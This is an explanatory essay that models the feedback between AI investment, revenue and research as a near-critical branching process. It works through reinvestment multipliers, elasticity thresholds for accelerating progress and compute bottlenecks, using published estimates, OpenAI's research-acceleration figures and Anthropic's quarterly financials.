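# Modelling AI investment feedback as a near-critical branching process

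## The AI investment loop and the branching process

Companies that build artificial intelligence spend heavily on chips and researchers. The better AI systems that result earn more revenue and attract more investors, which helps pay for the next round of chips and researchers. The strength of this feedback loop is measured by the reinvestment multiplier m, the average amount of new AI investment that one unit of AI investment eventually brings about. Each round of spending is larger than the last if m is well above one, and smaller if m is well below one, in which case the loop fades unless money keeps arriving from elsewhere. When m is close to one, small differences and luck determine whether investment fades out or keeps growing. Probability theory models chains of this kind as branching processes, which go back to a nineteenth-century puzzle about why family names die out.

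### One dollar round the loop

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives the company's own account of the loop. OpenAI spends money on chips and on researchers, who use the chips to train a stronger model. The stronger model improves the company's products, more people adopt them, and some of those people pay. That revenue buys more computing power, and the loop repeats. As evidence, Friar points out that OpenAI's computing power and revenue both grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. This growth is consistent with the loop, but it would also be consistent with investors paying for the chips while demand for chatbots grew for unrelated reasons, so it does not establish how much of the later spending was caused by the earlier spending.

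Revenue is only one way that AI investment can lead to more investment. Investors who see or expect a better model may value the company more highly and give it new capital long before customers have paid for anything. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats such expectations as central to the loop, since forecasts of AI's future value support market valuations and new infrastructure, and firms may then push automation harder to justify what they have spent. A later essay by Friar, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), likewise lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as support for the company's growth. A rival may also raise its own budget to keep up, in which case another company spends the first dollar's successor.

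As an invented example, suppose a dollar spent on a new model brings in 80 cents of extra revenue over the model's life. Running the model for customers costs 50 cents, and the company puts the other 30 into its next model. Impressed investors add 50 cents they would otherwise have invested outside AI, and a rival spends an extra 20 cents to keep up. The dollar has led to 30 + 50 + 20 = 100 cents of new AI investment. If that is the average, m = 1.

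The dollar in this example replaced itself even though it lost money, earning back only 30 cents after running costs. Conversely, a profitable product has a multiplier of zero if its owners take all the profit out as dividends and nobody else invests in response. So m depends on how much new investment a dollar causes, not on how much profit it makes. This makes m hard to measure, because money that investors would have put into AI anyway does not count as a successor, however soon after the first dollar it arrives. Only direct successors count, and any investment they cause belongs to later rounds.

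*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives some reason to think the loop could be strong. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model, which might earn almost twice the revenue. They can also train a better model, which might earn more per copy. According to the essay, without capable robots, more disembodied intelligence would eventually be of little use to anyone. Another chip would then earn less than it costs to make, and the loop would stop.

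This investment loop is distinct from the research loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so measuring one does not measure the other. The two loops do interact. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped optimise the software that serves its models to customers, and that this cut serving costs by 20 per cent. Such a saving leaves more of each dollar of revenue for reinvestment.

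### Branching processes

Athreya and Ney (2011) give the standard definition of a branching process in *T. E. Harris and Branching Processes*. The process starts with one or a few individuals. Each produces a random number of successors: none with probability p₀, one with probability p₁, two with probability p₂, and so on. These probabilities, called the offspring distribution, are the same for every individual, and each individual's number of successors is independent of the others'. The successors form the next generation and reproduce in the same way. The distribution has mean m = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + … and variance σ², which measures how widely the number of successors varies around m.

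In the investment loop the individual is a unit of investment and a generation is one full turn of the loop. A generation therefore has no fixed length in years, and how long a turn takes is a separate matter from how much money it brings back. A dollar is an awkward unit, because dollars succeed or fail in bulk, so it is easier to think of projects of equal size. Suppose each project funds no successor with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. Then

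m = (0 × 1/4) + (1 × 1/2) + (2 × 1/4) = 1,

and the variance is 1/2, since half of all projects miss the mean by exactly one.

The chain can easily die out even though the expected number of projects in each generation is one. The probability that it has ended after one generation is 1/4. It can end by the second generation in three ways: the first project funds nothing (1/4), it funds one successor that funds nothing (1/2 × 1/4), or it funds two that both fund nothing (1/4 × 1/16). These add up to 25/64, or about 39 per cent. Because the expected number of projects in the second generation is still one, the chains that survive to it have about 1.6 projects each on average. An observer who looked only at these survivors would wrongly conclude that the multiplier was comfortably above one.

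A process is subcritical when m is below one, critical when m equals one and supercritical when m is above one. The basic theorem in Athreya and Ney is that subcritical and critical processes die out with certainty, except when every individual has exactly one successor. A supercritical process has some chance of growing without limit, but it may still die out, usually early, while its numbers are small.

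That last point took a long time to settle. Jagers (2009), in *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective*, recounts that Francis Galton asked in 1873 what proportion of a nation's surnames would disappear after a given number of generations. Galton and the mathematician Henry Watson wrongly concluded that all of them eventually would, even in a growing population. The French statistician Bienaymé had known since 1845 that some lines survive in a growing population. Many still die out, and according to Jagers, realistic patterns of human reproduction in historic times can combine a mean of two successors with a 75 per cent chance that the line dies out. An AI project could likewise have a high multiplier on average and still probably leave nothing behind.

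Jagers also writes that assuming individuals reproduce independently of one another is proper as an idealisation but far from reality. The assumption is especially doubtful for AI projects, because they draw on many of the same investors and chip makers.

The definition so far leaves out money from outside the loop, such as a government grant or a stake that a retailer buys with profits from selling groceries, provided that earlier AI investment prompted neither. This outside funding corresponds to immigration in branching theory, where individuals arrive without a parent in the process. AI investment can continue after a chain of projects goes extinct, because outside funding keeps starting new chains.

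### Why the value one matters

Epidemics have the same structure. Each infected person passes the disease to a random number of others, and the average determines the course of the outbreak. Each round of cases is smaller than the last if the average is below one, while cases multiply if it is above one, as long as enough people remain to infect. In a nuclear reactor, the individuals are neutrons. A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it and release more neutrons, which may split further nuclei, escape, or be absorbed by other material. In both settings, an average of one means that each individual produces just enough others to replace itself.

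How close the multiplier m is to one matters as much as whether it exceeds one. At m = 0.9, one unit of investment leads on average to 0.9 units in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after that, and so on, for a total of ten units including the first. At m = 0.99, the total is a hundred. A 10% increase in m therefore raises the total tenfold while the loop is still subcritical.

Growth in spending is poor evidence that the multiplier m has passed one, because outside funding can make investment grow while m is still below one. Suppose ten new units arrive from outside in every generation and m is 0.9. Total investment then settles at a hundred units per generation, of which ninety descend from the previous generation and ten are new. If m rises to 0.99, the total climbs towards a thousand. Investment would grow for dozens of generations, even though the loop could not sustain itself for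 long if the outside money stopped.

### From atomic piles to returns on reinvestment

The comparison between thinking machines and chain reactions is older than the field of AI. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test for machines, likened a mind to an atomic pile and an idea to a neutron entering from outside. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them prompts on average less than one idea in reply, while a small proportion are supercritical and may build a whole theory from one idea. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief", not as a proof.

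The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, turned the thought into a prediction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The argument requires only that each machine can improve on the last. It leaves out how large the improvements are and whether they shrink. The omission is curious given Good's background, since the bibliography of *Les processus stochastiques de croissance en biologie*, a French work on random growth in biology, lists his 1949 paper on the number of individuals in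 a cascade process, an older name for a branching process.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that machines can go on improving machines without an explosion if ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or if research has to wait for a scarce input such as computing power or human judgement. They also include the investment loop, because higher economic output can finance more computing power and so ease that shortage.

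The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier recast Good's claim as a question about returns. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks what a system gets back when it invests computing power or better algorithms in cognitive work that yields still better computers and algorithms. He illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Whether the reaction would grow depended on the neutron multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it sets off. Yudkowsky remarks that k could be thought of as the neutrons' "return on investment".

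As the physicists drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, the neutron level rose after each pull and then levelled off. That is how a subcritical process behaves with a steady supply from outside, which uranium provides by emitting a few neutrons spontaneously. After the final pull the level did not settle. It doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, and k was only 1.0006. (The doubling was that slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge late.)

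Yudkowsky attaches a scenario to each of three ranges of k:

- With k below one there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further step in performance costs exponentially more computing power, so reinvested gains quickly converge on a limit.
- With k slightly above one there is an "intelligence combustion". AI joins a world economy that has long grown roughly exponentially, and raises its growth rate gradually.
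- With k far above one, and returns that arrive quickly, there is an "intelligence explosion". The argument here is that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce large gains in ability, and that an AI, unlike a person, can reinvest in its own hardware and algorithms.

He calls a pile critical when k is above one, whereas in branching theory a critical process has a mean of exactly one. He also states in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy, and he notes that the comparison fails in one place, since a capable agent will look for ways round an obstacle but uranium bricks do not push the rod back out. In his account cognitive ability multiplies, so his k belongs mainly to the research loop, and money is included as one means of buying hardware.

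Recent models also have thresholds, but none treats investment as a branching process. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for the research loop, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The model is deterministic, with no random offspring, and in its simplest version extra spending speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models investment. Its system settles down when the investment parameter is below a critical value, and swings between boom and bust indefinitely when it is above that value. This differs from a threshold between dying out and growing.

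No published work appears to fit a branching process to AI investment. The model therefore combines theorems from probability, accounts of the loop from companies and economists, and the idea of a threshold from writing on self-improving machines. The theorems are proven, but whether AI investment satisfies their assumptions is an open question. The dollar and project figures above are invented and only illustrate the mechanism.

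### Timelines and takeoff

A multiplier near one might affect both AI timelines and takeoff. A timeline is an estimate of how long it will be until advanced AI arrives, and takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up from ordinary growth to very fast change. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes when transformative AI might arrive from how fast change follows, which could take years or only days or weeks. Someone can consistently expect a late arrival and a fast takeoff, or an early arrival and a slow one. 80,000 Hours links takeoff speed to the feedback loops people emphasise. People who expect a fast takeoff, with an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months, mostly stress improvements in algorithms. People who expect a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years put more weight on chips and robots, where money has to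 be turned into physical equipment before it can earn anything.

A multiplier near one makes timelines hard to predict and takeoff hard to recognise. Suppose some milestone requires AI investment per generation to reach ten times its present level. With no outside funding and average luck, that takes about 47 generations at m = 1.05 and about 24 at m = 1.10, while at m = 0.95 it never happens. An uncertainty of a few hundredths in m can therefore move the date by many generations or mean that the milestone is never reached. Takeoff is hard to recognise because investment can rise for many generations both in a loop with m slightly above one and in a loop with m slightly below one and generous outside funding. Only the first can keep growing without ever more money from outside.

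## Which quantity has to exceed one: growth or acceleration

Models of AI feedback contain two easily confused quantities, each with a threshold at one. The first is the reinvestment multiplier m. If it is above one, AI investment grows exponentially. The second is an elasticity, the percentage by which AI progress speeds up when the level of AI technology rises by one per cent. If it is above one, AI progress accelerates. Either can happen without the other, so AI investment could grow for decades while progress does not accelerate.

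### Both thresholds in one equation

Let A be the level of AI technology, for example the efficiency of training algorithms, and suppose that

dA/dt = A^p.

The exponent p is the elasticity of new progress to existing progress. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^(p − 1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below one, stays constant if p equals one, and rises if p is above one. Starting from A = 1 at time zero, the solutions are:

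- For p = 0.8, A = (1 + 0.2t)^5. Each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before.
- For p = 1, A = e^t. Every doubling takes about 0.69 units of time.
- For p = 1.2, A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5. Each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before.

When p = 1.2, dividing both sides by A^1.2 and integrating gives A^(−0.2) = 1 − 0.2t. The right-hand side reaches zero at t = 5, where A becomes infinite (a finite-time singularity). Each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many fit into five units of time (0.647 + 0.563 + 0.490 + … = 5). No physical quantity becomes infinite, so p has to fall, or the equation has to fail in some other way, before t = 5.

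| Time | A for p = 0.8 | A for p = 1 | A for p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30.4 | 134 | 312,500,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The reinvestment multiplier m has no effect on p. Spending changes by the factor m per generation whatever its level, which corresponds to p = 1. At m = 1.05, investment grows by 5 per cent in both the tenth generation and the hundredth. At m = 2, it doubles every generation, which is much faster but still a constant rate. Growth would accelerate only if m rose as spending grew, or if each generation took less time than the last.

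If m is below one and there is no outside funding, investment dies out, whereas with p = 0.8 progress slows down but A still passes every level eventually. Despite its name, Burtsev's reproduction number for the research loop is closer to p than to m.

### A condition for the research loop

Cunningham and colleagues work out when the research loop produces acceleration. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which triples when researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. They call acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of A rises with A while inputs from outside the loop, such as human researchers and chips, stay constant.

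Existing algorithms affect the discovery of new ones in two ways. They can make it harder directly, because researchers find the easy improvements first, or easier, because ideas build on one another. Call the elasticity of this direct effect a. Better algorithms also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help with the research. Suppose that one per cent more efficiency raises capability by b per cent, and that one per cent more capability speeds up discovery by c per cent. One per cent more efficiency then speeds up discovery by b × c per cent through AI's own contribution. The growth rate of A is discovery divided by A, so it rises only if discovery increases by a larger percentage than A does:

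a + bc > 1.

The same rule covers any number of feedback loops that run through A alone. We multiply the elasticities along each loop, then add the products. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect a is well below one, and steady progress has required ever more research. Whether AI differs from these industries depends on bc.

To make the condition measurable, Cunningham and colleagues split c into two steps. One per cent more capability raises research effort by e per cent, and one per cent more effort speeds up discovery by d per cent. If a is below one, the condition then rearranges to

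r × e × b > 1, where r = d/(1 − a).

The return to research is r. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, the boost from growing effort (d times the growth rate of effort) equals the drag from harder problems ((1 − a) times the growth rate of efficiency). So r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, and researchers can estimate both growth rates from past data.

A research loop whose strength L = reb is below one still amplifies outside growth. Suppose new staff and chips raise research effort by g per cent a year. Algorithms improve by rg per cent a year in response, and the better AI adds to research effort, which raises the steady rate of improvement to rg/(1 − L) per cent. The loop therefore multiplies the effect of outside growth by 2.5 at L = 0.6 and by ten at L = 0.9. This is the same series that turned one unit of investment into ten at m = 0.9, applied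 to growth rates instead of dollars. A research loop just below the threshold would produce fast progress while companies kept adding staff and chips, and much slower progress once they stopped.

### How close current AI is

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They set r at one, because estimates put the growth of both algorithmic efficiency and research effort at about threefold a year. Across past models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 has added about 6.5 points to the index. They assume that a better algorithm helps as much as the computing power it saves. If e is the gain in research effort per index point, b is then about 6.5. The condition becomes 1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e has to exceed about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition,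 switching to the newer model would have to make research at Anthropic, which develops both, about 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineering at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. Compounded over 16 points, that gives the paper's estimate of the actual gain, about 9 per cent per point. The strength of the research loop is then roughly 0.09/0.15 = 0.6. Reaching the threshold of one over those 16 points would have taken about a tenfold uplift.

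Two of the weaknesses that Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge suggest that 0.6 is too high. They think the engineers very likely overestimated their uplift. Research output also rises by less than the engineers' speed-up, because research needs chips as well as people.

Another weakness works in the opposite direction: the 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point is probably rising. Suppose the first twelve points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the gain over the last four would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold.

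The result is equally sensitive to r. The threefold annual improvement in algorithms comes from a 2024 study, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If effort still triples each year, tenfold progress implies r = 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, which 9 per cent would exceed. Another estimate they list, 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs, would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. Effort may also now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than efficiency, r is below one.

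Another way to estimate e is from AI companies' spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the gain per index point equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a point in extra copies of the model. Older estimates imply that one point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies. For e to reach 0.15, running AI researchers would have to take about half of the research budget if a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, and all of it if a point is worth 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the actual share.

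A research note by two of the paper's authors from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The available numbers put the research loop within a factor of about two of the threshold, and any one of them is uncertain enough to change which side of the threshold the loop is on.

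### Acceleration that stops, or stays narrow

AI could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two steps, only one of which AI can improve. Progress may accelerate while that step uses most of the compute. Once it uses little, further improvements barely reduce the total, and the growth spurt ends. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, software that runs a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can get only twice as fast.

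METR has some direct evidence of such limits from a contest to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each one per cent of speed-up, according to interviews with contributors, and the returns to spending on it diminished much more slowly. This is only one task, but it measures how much more research extra spending on AI labour buys, which is what matters for the loop.

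Acceleration could also remain confined to AI research. AI systems learn most readily where a computer can check the answer, such as when making a program faster. They might become very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at the work that customers pay for. The research loop would then accelerate with little effect on revenue, and therefore little effect on the investment loop.

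### Full automation of software research

The loop strength of 0.6 describes AI that helps human researchers. If AI did all the research on AI software and the number of chips stayed fixed, a one per cent gain in software efficiency would allow one per cent more AI researchers to run. Research effort would rise in proportion to efficiency, so the loop strength would be r alone.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. It illustrates the threshold with AI researchers that each write one paper a month and double in number whenever efficiency doubles. If the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, the second six and the third 18, then one researcher needs two months for the first, two need three months for the second, and four need four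 and a half months for the third, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

Forethought bases its estimate of r mainly on Epoch AI's analyses of past software. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. These figures omit some kinds of progress, such as new capabilities, so Forethought raises its best guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range centred on one in proportional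 terms, because researchers made past gains with growing amounts of computing power and a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments.

Progress could still be very fast with r below one. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With r = 3, successive doublings would take 30, 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and so on. Whether r is above or below one determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the starting pace may matter more for the first year.

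### Adding money and other kinds of research

So far the number of chips has been constant. Cunningham and colleagues add the investment loop by letting output, Y, respond to AI capability and finance more computing power and data. Y can be the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one AI company. Let y be the elasticity of Y to capability. The condition for acceleration becomes a sum of three terms:

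reb + y(b_T + b_D) + rbys > 1.

The first term is the research loop. The second is the loop in which output funds training compute and data, whose effects on capability are b_T and b_D. In the third, output funds the computing power used in research, and s is the share of research spending that goes to computing power, again assuming that companies divide their budgets efficiently.

Cunningham and colleagues do not calibrate this version, but their other figures allow a rough illustration that ignores data. It uses 0.6 for the research loop, 6.5 for both b and b_T, and two-thirds for s, since an estimate they cite puts salaries at about a third of development costs. The condition is then 0.6 + 6.5y + 4.3y > 1, so y has to exceed about 0.04. The loops together would reach the threshold if one index point raised an AI company's budget by about 4 per cent, which compounds to about 1.8-fold over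 the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

That is a modest requirement, given that revenue at leading AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, though nobody knows how much of this growth came from better models. The equation also assumes that extra money buys chips at unchanged prices, which fails if factories or power grids cannot expand fast enough. Still, the conclusion that current feedback is too weak for acceleration applies to the research loop with a fixed number of chips. Including money for more chips could reverse that conclusion, although the response would be slower because data centres take time to build.

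In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for accelerating growth in economies where several kinds of research help one another and higher output pays for more research. They arrange the elasticities in a matrix, where each entry gives the percentage by which one technology or input speeds up the growth of another. Growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds one. A branching process with several types of individual has a condition of the same form, but its matrix contains average numbers of offspring, and a dominant eigenvalue above one means exponential growth rather than acceleration.

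In their model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5 per cent automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

A simplified version with only software and chips shows why a small share of automation can be enough. The amount of AI labour depends on the efficiency of software multiplied by the performance of chips, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the research in each field, while human effort stays constant. Research effort in the field then grows f times as fast as AI labour, and the field's technology grows r times as fast as its research effort. Adding the two fields gives the condition

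(f × r for software) + (f × r for chips) > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use r = 1 for software. For AI chips, Forethought estimates r = 5 from 2006 to 2022, which may be too high. With these values, if AI does the same fraction f of the research in both fields, the condition is 6f > 1, so 17 per cent is enough. If AI does all the software research and 5 per cent of the chip research, the sum is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If it does all the software research and no chip research, the sum is exactly one. In the full model, higher output also finances further research, which strengthens the feedback.

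### Chips as a bottleneck

The calculation above assumes that plentiful AI labour can make up for a shortage of other inputs. Critics of the intelligence explosion idea doubt this because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) makes the objection precise with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is above one, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of chips, but if it is below one, the number of chips caps research effort.

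For example, suppose σ is 0.5, labour and chips have equal weight, and research effort starts at one unit. Nine times as many researchers on the same chips would raise effort to 1.8 units, and no number of researchers could raise it above two. Once research effort is capped, AI labour can no longer drive acceleration. Only the direct effect a could, and only if it exceeded one. In that case, human researchers working at a constant rate would already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

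One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more companies increased compute per employee in response, the higher the estimated σ. The result was σ = 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible.

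Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with a count of experiments near the size of the largest current models. As those models grew, an experiment on that scale became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right. The higher estimate is also fragile, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. All these estimates assume that the ratio of research compute to training compute never changed, because Whitfill and Wu only had a figure for OpenAI in 2024.

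The disagreement depends largely on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models. Forethought argues that they do not. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, and better algorithms also let each experiment use less computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, neither point removes the bottleneck. If a small experiment can stand in for one a thousand times larger, companies can run a thousand times as many, but this one-off gain leaves the elasticities unchanged. To remove the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Better algorithms do not help either if companies also use them to train more powerful models, because experiments near the frontier then become more demanding as fast as the algorithms improve.

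Some algorithms may also work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress has mostly helped models trained with a lot of computing power. If that continues, better algorithms would eventually stop improving AI on a fixed stock of chips. But they also suggest that researchers looked for methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they might find methods suited to smaller runs.

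Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Tasks that still need people come to limit progress, but AI may take them over before they slow it much. This is a good answer to a shortage of human labour but a weaker one to a shortage of chips, because Whitfill and Wu already assume that AI can replace every researcher. Getting more chips requires either automating their design and manufacture or spending money on them, so the investment loop matters most when the research loop is weakest.

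### Research acceleration at OpenAI

Data from inside AI companies could narrow the uncertainty about e, the effect of better AI on research effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

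By these figures, AI labour has become a large input to research, but e depends on how much more research gets done as a result. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably lag behind such measures, because the tasks that agents cannot do take up a growing share of researchers' time and because computing power is limited. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

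In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration*. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives its main figures. In October agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to users. The growth-spurt model assumes such uneven ability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users consume up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, and that OpenAI considers humans still central to AI development.

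If a 46 per cent success rate meant that agents did 46 per cent of all research work without using any of the researchers' time, and the rest took people as long as before, researchers would get through at most 1/(1 − 0.46) = 1.85 times as much work. For the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported, agents would have to do three-quarters of the work, unless AI also made people faster at the remainder. The true share at OpenAI could be well below 46 per cent, since researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and presumably favour those the agents can do.

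## How AI spending comes back as new spending

Money for more chips could push AI past the threshold for acceleration even if the research loop alone falls short of it. How much money arrives depends on the reinvestment multiplier, which in accounting terms is

m = v × w + x.

Here v is the extra revenue that a dollar of AI investment earns over its life, w is the share of that revenue that companies reinvest in AI, and x is the new capital that investors, lenders and rivals commit to AI because of that investment's results. In the invented example, the dollar earned 80 cents and its owner reinvested 30 of them, so v = 0.8 and w = 0.375. Investors and a rival added 70 cents, so x = 0.7 and m = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. Although the capital in x comes from outside the company that spent the first dollar, it does not count as outside funding, because earlier AI investment attracted it.

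The same money is easily counted twice. A loan of 50 cents against future sales adds 0.5 to x today, but the company must later repay it from revenue it could have reinvested, which lowers w. One AI company's investment is also often another's revenue. When Anthropic rents chips from Google and Google spends the proceeds on more chips, adding up both companies' spending counts part of the money twice. For the industry as a whole, v should include only what customers outside the industry pay.

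### The average dollar and the marginal dollar

The last dollar a company spends usually earns less than its average dollar, because companies fund their best ideas first. Anthropic's stock market prospectus allows a rough comparison of the two. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, gives revenue and computing costs from the prospectus, and the other figures below are calculated from these. The last column divides the rise in revenue since the previous quarter by the rise in computing costs.

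| 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per compute dollar | Extra revenue per extra compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | – |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | 3.2 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | 1.25 |

In the third quarter, the average dollar spent on compute came with $1.72 of revenue, but each extra dollar came with only about $1.25. In the second quarter, extra dollars had come with more revenue than the average dollar.

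Part of this drop may be temporary. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, the marginal figure would have been about 1.4.

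These ratios are only a loose guide to v. Computing costs include the cost of serving customers, which is not investment. Causation also runs both ways, because more compute makes a better product and the company has to rent more compute when a product is popular.

It would be a mistake to estimate m by multiplying revenue per compute dollar (1.72) by the share of revenue that Anthropic spends on compute (58 per cent). The product is one for any company, because each ratio is the reciprocal of the other.

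In a branching process, each unit has the same expected number of successors however many other units there are, so the average and marginal multipliers are equal. With diminishing returns, they differ. The average multiplier then determines whether the loop can sustain its current spending, and the marginal multiplier determines how much further spending an extra dollar generates.

### Money earned and money raised

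Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion with Oracle and SpaceX included. Klein also puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5 per cent of GDP, compared with a stable average of 1.3 per cent from 2009 to 2024. Not all of this spending is for AI, but it has risen very fast since the end of 2024.

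Older businesses have paid for much of the AI spending. In the third quarter, Alphabet took in $63.4 billion from search and related advertising and $30.7 billion from its cloud business, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If Alphabet would spend its advertising profits on AI regardless of how its earlier AI spending turned out, those profits are outside funding, which can keep investment growing even when m is below one.

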